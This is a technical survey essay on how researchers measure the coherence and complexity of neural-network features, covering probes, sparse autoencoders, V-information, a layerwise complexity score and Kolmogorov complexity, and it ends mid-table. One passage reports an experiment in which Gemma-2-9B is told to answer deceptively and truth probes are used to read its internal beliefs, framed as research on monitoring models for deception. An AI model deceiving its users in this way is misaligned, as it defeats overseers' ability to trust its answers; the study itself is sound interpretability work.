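# Measuring the coherence and complexity of learned features in neural networks

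## What is a learned feature, and what does it take to measure a property of one?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which a training procedure sets by repeated correction on examples. Engineers design the procedure but do not decide what the trained network will compute. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to find out what it computes by examining the intermediate results between input and output. Researchers in this field speak of the features a network has learned, and they describe them in words with a long history in philosophy, such as "simple", "complex", "consistent", "coherent" and "having parts". Several research traditions, mostly working separately, have tried to turn these words into quantities that a computer can calculate.

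Such quantities would have practical uses. Two models can give the same answers through different internal processes, and a measure of internal structure would show how much those processes differ. Disputes between rival explanations of a behaviour often come down to one side calling the other's account too complicated, which is hard to settle without a way to measure complexity. Developers also hope to monitor AI systems for deception by reading what a model treats as true from its internals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists this kind of monitoring among the field's main goals. A reading of a model's beliefs deserves little trust, however, if it does not behave as beliefs should.

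### Activations, features and superposition

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called its activation for that input. In many layers, each number is the output of one unit, called a neuron. A list of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, so researchers speak of activation space and directions in it. A layer's activations over many inputs together form a representation.

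A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being in French or mentioning the colour blue. A more precise definition has proved hard to find. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three. The first counts any function of the input, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes anything a protein-folding model represents but chemists have not discovered. The third, which they tentatively adopted, counts properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They conceded that this definition is slightly circular. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects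 its presence or expression.

The 2022 definitions concern properties of the input, while the 2026 definition concerns something inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces much confusion to this double use of "feature". Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle and the property it stands for the content. For example, "Golden Gate Bridge" is a content, and a direction in activation space may be its vehicle. A measurement of the vehicle need not hold for the content, or vice versa.

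In the usual model, every feature has a direction, and an activation is a weighted sum of directions:

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Here W₁ is the direction of the first feature and x₁ is its strength in the present input. The evidence for this picture goes back to word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) later narrowed the claim to two properties, that features add together and that a feature's intensity corresponds to scaling. A single feature may therefore occupy several dimensions. Probably not everything in a network fits even this looser description.

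Networks appear to store more features than they have neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it by training a tiny network to pass five features through two neurons and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold far more features, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

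Superposition causes interference between features, which is easy to calculate for the pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so if one feature is present at strength 1, a measurement along its neighbour's direction gives cos 72°, about 0.31, even though the neighbour is absent. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes this error, provided that only one feature is present at a time. If two features that are not neighbours occur together, each at strength 1, the absent feature between them reads 0.62 and the two present ones read 0.19 each. After the subtraction, only the absent feature reads above zero. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. It also explains why many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and why we can't identify a network's features simply by looking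 at its individual neurons.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from activations. They collect sentences labeled for the property, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, record the activation vector h for each, and fit weights w so that the weighted sum w·h is high for one label and low for the other. If the probe succeeds on sentences outside its training set, the activations carry information about the property.

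Probes can find only what someone has labelled. They can also succeed by memorising which label goes with each word. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard safeguard, a control task in which word types receive random labels. If a probe does equally well on the random labels, its success on the real ones is very little evidence about the network.

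A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network trained without labels. Its encoder turns an activation into a sparse code, a long list of coefficients that are nearly all zero. Its decoder multiplies each coefficient by a fixed direction from a large dictionary and adds up the results. Each dictionary entry is called an SAE latent. Training reduces the error in reproducing the original activation and, in the common version, also penalises the total size of the coefficients.

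Suppose a layer has two neurons and a dictionary of three latents with directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). The activation (2.2, 1.6) equals 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives the code (1, 2, 0). If the first latent responds to French and the second to recipes, this code describes the activation as slightly French and strongly recipe-like. Another equally exact sum is 3.4 × (1, 0) + 2 × (−0.6, 0.8). The penalty favours the first sum because its coefficients total 3, while those of the second total 5.4.

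An SAE latent is therefore only a candidate for a feature, and its quality depends on whether sparsity was the right thing to reward. The SAE's reconstruction also loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million latents, and the model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Newer designs exist, but Barez and colleagues still warn that many extracted features may be illusory or play no causal role.

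An intervention is a change made to an activation to see what happens to the output. Ablation removes part of the activation, for instance by subtracting a latent's contribution. Patching copies an activation from one run into another. For example, a researcher might take activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" and insert them into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the replaced activations mattered to the difference between the two answers. The test gives no information about what the two runs share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

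### Readable information and used information

A successful probe shows that information can be decoded from a network, but not that the network uses it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, gives biological examples of the difference between containing information and using it. The output of the retina contains the identity of the object in view, but in a form that no simple decoder can extract. A rat's brain might hold the texture of a maze's walls in a convenient form, even though the texture has no bearing on where the food is. Information that is both relevant and convenient can still go unused.

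Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap in one language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer deceptively when marking factual statements True or False. A truth probe on layer 20 separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly (0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They then split the activations with an SAE of 16,384 latents and ranked the latents by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each one. Twelve latents appeared in the top hundred of both rankings, which is well above the 0.6 expected by chance but still a small minority.

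Ablation showed that the difference matters. Removing 16 latents that ranked high in both rankings flipped 13 per cent of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 per cent. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random latents flipped 1 per cent. However, removing the probe-only latents shifted the probe's output more than removing the shared ones did.

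The result is somewhat narrower than the paper's title suggests. In one model at one layer, the geometry of the probe's weights alone was not enough to identify the latents the model used. Removing the whole probe direction still flipped 18 per cent of answers, so the direction did affect them. Removing 16 latents chosen for both their alignment with the probe and how strongly they fire flipped nearly as many.

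### Harding's three criteria

Philosophers of cognitive science hold that a state must do more than carry information to represent something. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives an experimental test for each of three conditions that many of them accept. On this account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

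The information criterion becomes the existence of a successful probe. The justification is a piece of information theory. Mutual information measures how much knowing the activation h reduces uncertainty about the property Z:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the entropy, or average uncertainty, of the property, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's expected prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, is at least H(Z | h). If subjects are singular half the time, H(Z) is 1 bit, so if a probe has an expected error of 0.2 bits, the activations contain at least 0.8 bits of information about whether the subject is singular.

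Use is harder to test, because nobody knows how the later layers decode what they receive. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. An ablating intervention has to make *every* successful probe that is a plausible stand-in less certain about the property, while probes for other properties keep nearly the same predictions. If the system's output then gets worse in the way expected from losing that information, the system was using it. Suppose a model that is about to continue "the man with the children" puts 99 per cent on "is" and 1 per cent on "are". If removing information about number changes this to 50–50, that counts as evidence of use. A switch to 99 per cent "was" and 1 per cent "were" does not, even if it makes the model's performance worse.

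By this standard, the Gemma experiment easily passes the first test but only partly passes the second. The model's answer flipped on 90 of 800 statements, 86 of them from True to False, and the model remained about as confident as before. Tiwari and colleagues reasonably take the consistent direction as a sign of causal control. But losing information should make a model less confident, so the result looks more like a changed value than a missing one.

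To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter does the reverse and corrects the activation. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone suggests this is because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The experimenter shifts the activation until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, keeps other properties fixed, and checks whether the model now rates the sentence as more acceptable.

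Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts something close to the first two criteria but rejects the third. Harding includes the third because correct representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. Yetman responds that a driver who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably fail, while a driver whose map is accurate only for the highways will do well on them. Accuracy alone explains neither outcome, so in Yetman's view it has no place in a test for representation. Yetman also objects to tying representation to a single task, because a map should help explain every journey across the city.

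The maps do show that accuracy and success do not always go together, but we still need a notion of internal error. Baker and colleagues describe a person in prism glasses who reaches left for an object on the right. The visual system carries as much information about the scene as it would without the glasses, so information alone gives no reason to call anything a mistake. The example does not refute Yetman's conditions, which require more than information. But showing that a model has got something wrong internally, rather than finding which states drive its behaviour, requires Harding's third criterion or a substitute for it.

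### From a word to a number

Operationalising a property means replacing an informal understanding of it with a procedure that yields a number. Harding's treatment of representation is a good example to follow because its stages are clear. Harding settles which sense of "representation" is meant, chooses a quantity to measure, states the assumptions behind it, and tests it on cases where the answer is already known.

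"Coherent" has several senses, and one has to be specified before coherence can be measured. A language model's latent for rivers may be called coherent because the passages that activate it belong together, such as passages about estuaries, deltas and river banks but not savings banks. The word may also describe the model's judgements. If a truth probe gives a probability of 0.9 to "the Danube flows into the Black Sea" and 0.6 to its negation, the two judgements do not cohere. Or it may mean that the structure persists when the inputs change slightly, so that the Danube stays close to the Rhine and far from the Sahara in activation space. A model could do well on any one of these and badly on the others. In the Gemma experiment, the word refers instead to the share of outputs that were a valid True or False.

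Superposition illustrates the remaining stages. One candidate measure of how many features share each neuron is the sum of the squared lengths of all the feature directions, divided by the number of neurons. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) adapts this measure from the earlier toy models as a baseline. For two features at right angles on two neurons, with directions of length 1, it gives 1. For the pentagon, it correctly gives 2.5. The measure requires a list of the directions, which is available for a toy model but not for a trained language model. The paper therefore uses SAEs to find them, so any errors in the SAE affect the result.

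Outside toy models, researchers rarely know the correct explanation of a network before they start measuring, but they can build a network whose explanation they know. Sharkey and colleagues describe how researchers do this by compiling a simple program into a network's weights. Harding suggests an easier check for ordinary models. If ablating information about grammatical number damages the output on a sentence where number could not matter, the intervention has disturbed some other property, and the experimenter should distrust its results on other sentences too.

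## How much computation does a feature take?

An image classifier can detect blue sky almost directly from the pixel values. Detecting a cat's whiskers takes far more processing, because whiskers are thin, can appear anywhere in the picture and look much like scratches or blades of grass. In one sense, then, a feature is complex if much of the network's processing has to happen before a simple probe can read it. This is separate from description length. For example, "an odd number of these twenty switches are on" is a short description, but no weighted sum of the switches can detect whether it is true.

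### Why ordinary information theory cannot measure it

An obvious approach would be to calculate how much information each layer contains about the feature, using the mutual information that Harding's first test relies on. But the network computes the feature from the pixels, so the pixels already contain all the information there is. Later layers can lose some of it but cannot add any. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality, and it holds for any processing t:

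I(t(X); Z) ≤ I(X; Z)

Mutual information between an image and a feature doesn't measure how much computation it takes to extract the feature, because it places no limit on the decoder's computing power. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an image encrypted with a standard cipher. The key reverses the cipher exactly, so the encrypted image has the same mutual information with every feature as the original. Without the key, though, training a classifier on encrypted images would be far harder.

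Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, solved this by limiting the decoder to a stated family of functions, V. The family might contain all linear probes, for example. The V-entropy of a feature Z given an activation X is the lowest average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, that any member f of the family can reach:

H_V(Z | X) = inf E[−log f(Z | X)], over all f in V

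H_V(Z) is the same thing for a decoder that has to guess without seeing X. The V-information is the improvement that X brings:

I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

The family V must include the option of ignoring X, which guarantees that V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information becomes ordinary mutual information. The notation uses an arrow because the V-information from X to Y can differ from that from Y to X. For example, recovering a message without the key is harder than encrypting it. V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is notoriously hard to estimate for long lists of numbers. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of V-information estimates from a finite sample, provided the family is simple enough.

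Most importantly, processing can create V-information. Suppose two switches, a and b, are each on half the time, independently, and the feature is whether exactly one of them is on. The switches determine the feature completely, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. A linear probe gets no V-information from them, because its best prediction is always one half. Now add a layer with one extra unit, ab, which equals 1 only when both switches are on. The feature is then a weighted sum, a + b − 2ab, so a linear probe can predict it perfectly, even though the mutual information is still 1 bit.

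The example also shows that the result depends on the decoder family. A decoder that could multiply a by b would have read the feature from the switches at the start. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the idea to comparisons between representations.

### From V-information to a complexity score

Fel and colleagues chose linear probes that output a bell curve of fixed width, centred on the predicted value. With the variance of the curve set to ½, the cross-entropy equals the squared prediction error plus a constant, and the constant cancels in the subtraction. A decoder that sees no activation does best by guessing the feature's mean, which gives an average squared error of Var(z), the feature's variance. A decoder that sees the activation h is left with the error of a linear regression. So

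I_V(h → z) = Var(z) − (error of the regression) = Var(z) × R²

where R² is the share of the feature's variance that the regression explains. The complexity score K averages this over the n layers of the network and subtracts the result from 1:

K(z, x) = 1 − (1/n) × [I_V(f₁(x) → z) + … + I_V(fₙ(x) → z)]

Here f₁(x) is the activation of the first layer for input x, and so on. Suppose a five-layer network has a feature for sky and a feature for whiskers, each with variance 1. The readings for sky are 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, so their mean is 0.90 and K is 0.10. The readings for whiskers are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, so their mean is 0.26 and K is 0.74. A high K therefore means a complex feature. Fel and colleagues reverse the scale in one sentence of the paper, but high means complex in their formula, appendix and results.

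K lies between 0 and 1 if the feature's variance is 1. The formula doesn't guarantee this range in general, though Fel and colleagues report that their scores fell within it. A feature with variance 0.25 would get a K of at least 0.75 even if it could be read perfectly from every layer, so unless all features have the same variance, K partly measures how much a feature varies. Dividing each reading by Var(z), which gives R², would remove this problem.

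Averaging also loses information. A feature with a reading of 0.26 in all five layers gets the same score as the whiskers, 0.74, even though it never becomes readable and there is no evidence that later layers help compute it.

### Ten thousand features of an image classifier

Fel and colleagues applied the score to ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, which they trained on the 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet. After 90 epochs (passes through the data), it classified 78.9 per cent of the validation images correctly. They then built a dictionary of 10,000 directions for the penultimate layer, which has 2,048 channels. Their method, non-negative matrix factorisation, resembles an SAE but allows no negative numbers in the directions or coefficients. Predictions from the rebuilt activations matched the original predictions more than 99 per cent of the time.

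Fel and colleagues computed K for every feature on 20,000 validation images, sorted the features into 150 clusters and examined 30 clusters across the range of complexity. The simple clusters responded to sky, sea, grass, lines, blurred backgrounds and, less predictably, watermarks. Those in the middle responded to low-quality images, trademarks and parts of people, although ImageNet has no class for people. The most complex clusters included ears, curves, insect legs and whiskers. Vision models are known to have trouble with thread-like structures, so this order is at least plausible. They present this analysis as exploratory, and it depends on people naming the clusters.

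The next experiment concerned the route that features take through the network. Each block of a ResNet adds something to what it receives:

f₍ℓ₊₁₎(x) = f_ℓ(x) + g_ℓ(f_ℓ(x))

The first term is the residual connection, which copies the activation forward unchanged, and the second is the block's new computation. For the 100 simplest and the 100 most complex features, Fel and colleagues measured how similar each term was to the feature's final value. From about the third block on, the copied term already contained nearly everything about the simple features. For the complex features, both terms grew gradually more similar to the final value through the network. Some of this follows from the definition, since a feature with a low K must be readable early. The experiment also shows that residual connections carry such features to the end with little further change.

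Complex features also appeared later in training. Fel and colleagues used linear probes to try to read the finished network's features from its penultimate layer at each earlier epoch. Averaging over epochs instead of layers gave a lateness score, which had a moderate correlation of nearly 0.5 with K. Some of this correlation may come from how the scores are defined. Both contain the factor Var(z), so a feature that varies little will look both complex and late unless the variances are equalised first.

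### Are complex features less important?

A single linear map turns the penultimate layer into the output, so each feature adds its value times a fixed weight to each class's score. Fel and colleagues defined a feature's importance as the average size of this contribution. Importance had no clear relation to K after one epoch of training, but after 90 epochs the important features were mostly simple. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias, and many suspect that it explains why networks rely on shortcuts, such as recognising an animal by its texture instead of its shape.

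However, the network's performance dropped noticeably when Fel and colleagues progressively removed the complex features, starting with the most complex. They call these "support features", which each contribute little but together contribute a good deal. Adding random noise to an image also changed the values of complex features more than those of simpler ones.

A controlled experiment gives reason for caution about the importance result. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 binary inputs to report two features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Each feature determined one output, so they were equally important by design, and the networks learned both perfectly. Yet the easy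 feature explained more than half of the variance in the penultimate layer and the hard one only about 5 per cent, according to a later summary by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) in *Representation biases*.

The method of Fel and colleagues is vulnerable to this bias, because a dictionary that minimises reconstruction error captures high-variance features best. A complex feature that the network relies on heavily could be scattered over several dictionary entries, each of which looks unimportant. Lampinen and colleagues found that such scattering happens. A network can compute a hard feature in several ways, which leave different patterns in the activations. When they trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs towards its share of the variance, the gap disappeared.

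Surprisingly, Fel and colleagues found that important features became simpler during training. They extracted a new dictionary at each epoch. The average K of all features rose quickly and then levelled off, but K fell among the most important 1 per cent. They compare this to sedimentation, with the important features settling into earlier layers. But because the dictionary is new at each epoch, the top 1 per cent may not contain the same features throughout. Individual features may have become simpler, or simple ones may have displaced complex ones. Fel and colleagues suggest that frequency may also play a part, since features that occur often tend to be more important.

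### Does every layer make a feature as readable as it can?

K measures computation only if each layer makes the feature as linearly readable as possible at that depth. Fel and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because a classifier has to make its inputs linearly separable. If the assumption fails, the readings are too low and K is too high, so K is better understood as an upper estimate of how much computation a feature needs.

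They concede that the assumption clearly fails early in training, when the network represents some features in a more complicated way than necessary. This affects the sedimentation result, because a fall in K could mean either that the network found a shorter computation or that an early layer already had most of what was needed in a form that linear probes could not read.

Lampinen and colleagues discuss the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A network built this way could compute even the simplest feature in its first layer, and a linear probe would find nothing until the final decryption. The example shows that a linear probe isn't guaranteed to find a feature the network has computed, although nobody expects ordinary training to produce such a network.

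Features can also become readable and then fade. Readings of 0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 give a K of 0.28, while 0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 give 0.64, although both features became readable at the same layer. Something similar happens in language models. *Exploring Concept Depth* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained a linear probe on every layer of nine models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families. On a set of true and false statements about cities, accuracy rose sharply in the lower layers and stayed high. On two reasoning tasks, it peaked in the middle layers and then declined. In five more recent models, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found that the best layer for judging whether an answer is correct was 56 to 70 per cent of the way through, although the experiment covered no shallower layers. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*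 (2025) raises the possibility that a model loses access to some grammatical information and later regains it.

Other features behave more as K requires. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) used linear probes to predict numerical scores that appeared in the prompt. R² was low in the first third of the layers, moderate in the middle third, and peaked above 0.85 in the last third. The probes read the activations at the scores' own positions, so the numbers were presumably there from the start and only became easier to read.

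One remedy for fading is to record only the layer where a feature first becomes readable. Jin and colleagues do this with a "jumping point", the first layer at which probe accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the previous layer. This definition can miss gradual improvement. If accuracy climbs from 0.50 to 0.54, 0.58, 0.62 and 0.66 over successive layers, none of them counts as a jumping point.

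Even when the assumption holds, a low K is not evidence that the network learned anything about the feature, because random layers can preserve a simple property. Lampinen and colleagues could read their easy feature with at least 98 per cent accuracy from the penultimate layer of an untrained network.

### Three other measures

In *Interpreting and Disentangling Feature Components of Various Complexity from DNNs*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2020) define a component of complexity order l as one that a network with l nonlinear layers can compute but a network with l − 1 cannot. To find these components, they train new networks of increasing depth to imitate the activations of one layer in the original network, rather than relying on the original's own intermediate layers. The component of order 5, for example, is what the network of depth 5 reproduces and the network of depth 4 does not. Each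 order's share of the total variance then gives a complexity profile of the layer.

This is closer to a minimum amount of computation, but it relies on an assumption about how the imitators are trained instead of one about the original network. In principle, an imitator as deep as the original could reproduce it perfectly. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that in practice it does not, so they use the profile to compare networks and not as an exact count. They do report that imitators of different widths gave similar profiles.

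In *Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity*, Chen, Zhou and Yan (2023) define a layer's "feature complexity" as the number of its features that are not equivalent to one another. Their algorithm compares the incoming and outgoing weights of every pair of units, merges pairs that nearly match, and repeats. If it reduces a layer of 512 units to 300, the layer's complexity is 300. They found that larger networks contain more duplicates and that, among networks of the same structure, those with higher complexity perform better. They also found that complexity rises and then falls through the layers.

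A layer with 300 different colour detectors could score high on this measure, even though none of them takes much computation. Fel and colleagues nevertheless argue that the two approaches are linked, because features with a high K are less redundant. They tested redundancy by masking up to 90 per cent of the neurons and checking whether the feature survived. This detects whether a feature is spread over many neurons, not whether two units are duplicates, so the evidence for the link is indirect.

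Janik and Witaszczyk (2020), in *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations*, start from circuit complexity, the smallest number of elementary operations that a computation needs. A chain of linear operations is equivalent to a single one, so they count only nonlinearity. In most modern image networks, a neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive (the neuron is "on") and zero otherwise ("off"). A neuron that is always on or always off acts as a linear function and adds no complexity. A neuron that is on for half of the inputs adds 1 bit, the entropy of its on-off state. The complexity of a layer is the entropy of its whole on-off pattern, so two such neurons add 2 bits if they switch independently but only 1 bit if they always switch together.

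Janik and Witaszczyk's measure shows how much nonlinear switching a layer does on a given dataset. It does not find the smallest circuit, and they describe circuit complexity only as a heuristic motivation. The measure also does not identify which feature the switching is for.

### Language models

Nobody seems to have published K scores for the SAE latents of a language model. One difficulty is that a language model has an activation for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the experimenter has to choose which tokens to read. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), probes for four concepts in Llama-3-8B performed close to chance on the embedding of a single token (the list of numbers that enters the first layer), but reached 87 per cent on the average embedding of all the tokens. Averaging would therefore give these concepts a much lower K, because it makes them readable before the first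 layer.

Layers are also a doubtful unit of computation in these models. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes 2025 experiments suggesting that deeper language models do not use their extra layers for more complex computation. If so, a feature that becomes readable at layer 20 of one model did not necessarily take more computation than one that becomes readable at layer 10 of another.

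Most recent work on language models and similar networks uses "complexity" to mean something other than the amount of computation a feature takes. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) defines the complexity of an SAE latent as the number of different token types that activate it. In a model of medical records, the average rose tenfold between layer 0 and layer 6, to about 30. This count measures breadth. A latent that responds to any of 30 drug names could be a simple lookup, while one that responds only to the word "bank", and only when it means the side of a river, needs information from the rest of the sentence.

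*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the findings about training. It applied a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that finds features shared across several versions of a model, to 32 training snapshots of the Pythia models. Claude Sonnet 4 then rated 100 features from 1 (simple) to 5 (complex), based on the text that activated them most strongly. Features with higher ratings tended to peak later in training, with a correlation of 0.31. The direction matches the result for images, but the correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation, and the ratings measure apparent complexity as judged by another language model. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports a similar shift in Pythia-1B, from detectors for particular tokens to detectors for grammatical categories.

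Ge and colleagues also report a smaller result that does not depend on ratings. Previous-token features respond to whatever token came just before. Induction features respond when a token appears for the second time, and help the model predict that whatever followed it the first time will follow again. Earlier research found that the parts of a model that do this depend on parts that track the previous token, so an induction feature needs at least one more step of computation than a previous-token feature. In Pythia-6.9B, the previous-token features arose at around 1,000 to 5,000 training steps, and the induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000.

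## Is a complex feature one that needs a long description?

Another way to measure something's complexity is by the length of its shortest description. We can describe a feature, an explanation of how a network detects it, or the whole network. Consider a small network that adds two numbers on a clock with 53 hours. One of its features might be that the sum is 7, which takes a line to define. If the network has only memorised its training examples, an explanation of how it detects this feature is a list of the pairs it has seen that add up to 7. If it has found a general method, the explanation describes that method instead. The whole network has to handle all 53 sums, so it has a complexity of its own. The theory of description length applies to all three, but most practical measures concern explanations and networks, not single features.

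### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a bit string x is the length of the shortest computer program that prints x and then stops. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of ten thousand 1s in a row, which a one-line loop can print. A short program can also print the digits of π, even though they look random.

No program can calculate K(x) for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. But that short program would then be a description of the string in under a million bits, which is a contradiction. The length of any program that prints x is still an upper bound on K(x). In practice, people often use the size of a compressed file as an estimate, but they generally can't rule out a shorter program.

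K(x) also depends on the programming language. A Java program becomes a Lisp program if we put a Java interpreter, written in Lisp, in front of it. The interpreter has a fixed length, so the complexities of any string in the two languages differ by at most a constant:

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C

If C is 100,000 bits, it hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it can determine almost all of the measured complexity of a string of a hundred bits. Grünwald and Vitányi conclude that we can use the theory to compare how complexity grows as strings get longer, but that a statement like K(a) = b "is not very meaningful".

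### Grue

A single feature is a short object, so the constant matters a great deal. Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle shows why. An object is grue if someone observes it before time t and it is green, or if nobody observes it before t and it is blue. "Bleen" is the same with the colours swapped. Before t, every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" lead to different predictions about emeralds that people first observe later.

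Whether "green" or "grue" has the shorter description depends on the language's basic words. "Grue" needs a clause about time if those words are "green" and "blue", but "green" needs one if they are "grue" and "bleen": an object is green if someone observes it before t and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) treats this as a choice of description language. A sufficiently expressive language can define green and blue once and then refer back to the definitions, so the extra length is a constant. That constant matters little in a long theory of colour, but the description of a single feature consists entirely of its definition.

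The same problem arises with SAE latents. A latent might respond to both closing brackets in computer code and the last words of poems. Its English description would be long, but the network may use it as one basic signal. The length of the description partly measures how well the feature matches English vocabulary. Writing out the direction itself doesn't solve the problem, because at 8 bits per number, every direction in GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space takes 6,144 bits, whether it represents commas or irony.

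*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concedes that it is hard to formally define a natural choice of language for descriptions, and suggests putting everything we already know in front of the short string, which makes the whole string long. For features, this would mean measuring how many bits a description adds to a stated body of background knowledge. That seems sensible, but researchers would have to use the same background for their numbers to be comparable.

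The two standard defences of the theory also conflict when people use it for prediction. Solomonoff prediction gives more weight to hypotheses with short programs. Critics object that it depends on the programming language and that no computer can carry it out. Defenders reply that the choice of language stops mattering with enough data, and that computers can approximate the method. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that the two replies are incompatible, because no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the method itself.

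### Structure and noise

Even in an agreed language, noise has the highest Kolmogorov complexity. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of a million bits can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. A record of a million coin flips will therefore almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. An organised text of the same length has a lower complexity because its patterns make it compressible. An SAE latent that was on at random half the time would have a more complex activity record than any meaningful latent.

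The usual repair is to split the description into two parts. Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, write the total length as

L(x) = K(m) + l_m(x)

where K(m) is the length of a model that captures the regularities in x, and l_m(x) is the number of bits needed to specify x once we have the model. If the model assigns x a probability m(x), the second part is −log₂ m(x).

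Suppose a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, and we record a million flips. A model that treats the coin as fair is very short but leaves a million bits of data. Stating the number of heads adds about 20 bits to the model and cuts the data to about 469,000 bits. Putting the whole record in the model would leave nothing for the data part, but the total would be no shorter. The sophistication of a string is the length of the model in the shortest two-part description, and if several models tie, we take the shortest one. Here it is a little over 20 bits, and the remaining 469,000 or so bits are noise.

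Fair coin flips and a row of 1s are at opposite ends of the scale of Kolmogorov complexity, but both have low sophistication. We would expect English text to have higher sophistication, because a good model of it has to include spelling, grammar and much else. According to *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), Kolmogorov proposed this kind of two-part description in a talk in Tallinn in 1974, and the name "sophistication" comes from Koppel and Atlan.

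However, *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024) argues that the theory does not apply to strings in the physical world because it allows too many models. One allowed model of a text is "all strings that some program of at most k bits prints within T steps", which takes very few bits to state. We can then identify the text by its program, which counts as data. The grammar therefore ends up in the part meant for noise, so the text's sophistication is close to zero. The exceptions are strings that contain a lot of information about which programs eventually stop, and we have no reason to expect such strings in practice.

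A useful version of sophistication therefore has to restrict the models it allows, and the result will depend on the restriction.

### Choosing among sparse autoencoders

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, allow only models that take the form of an SAE. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the SAE's decoder once, as the model, and then a sparse code for each activation. With enough data, the codes make up nearly all of the message. For each activation, they need at most about

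L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits

where L₀ is the number of active latents, D is the size of the dictionary, and B is the number of bits for each latent's strength. The log₂ D bits identify which latent is active.

They compare three ways of sending the activations of GPT-2, with 7 bits for each strength:

| What the sender transmits | Numbers sent per token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| The activation itself | 768 | 5,376 |
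| The code from an SAE with 25,000 latents | 65 | 1,405 |
| One latent from a dictionary with an entry for every possible 128-token input | 1 | about 2,006 |

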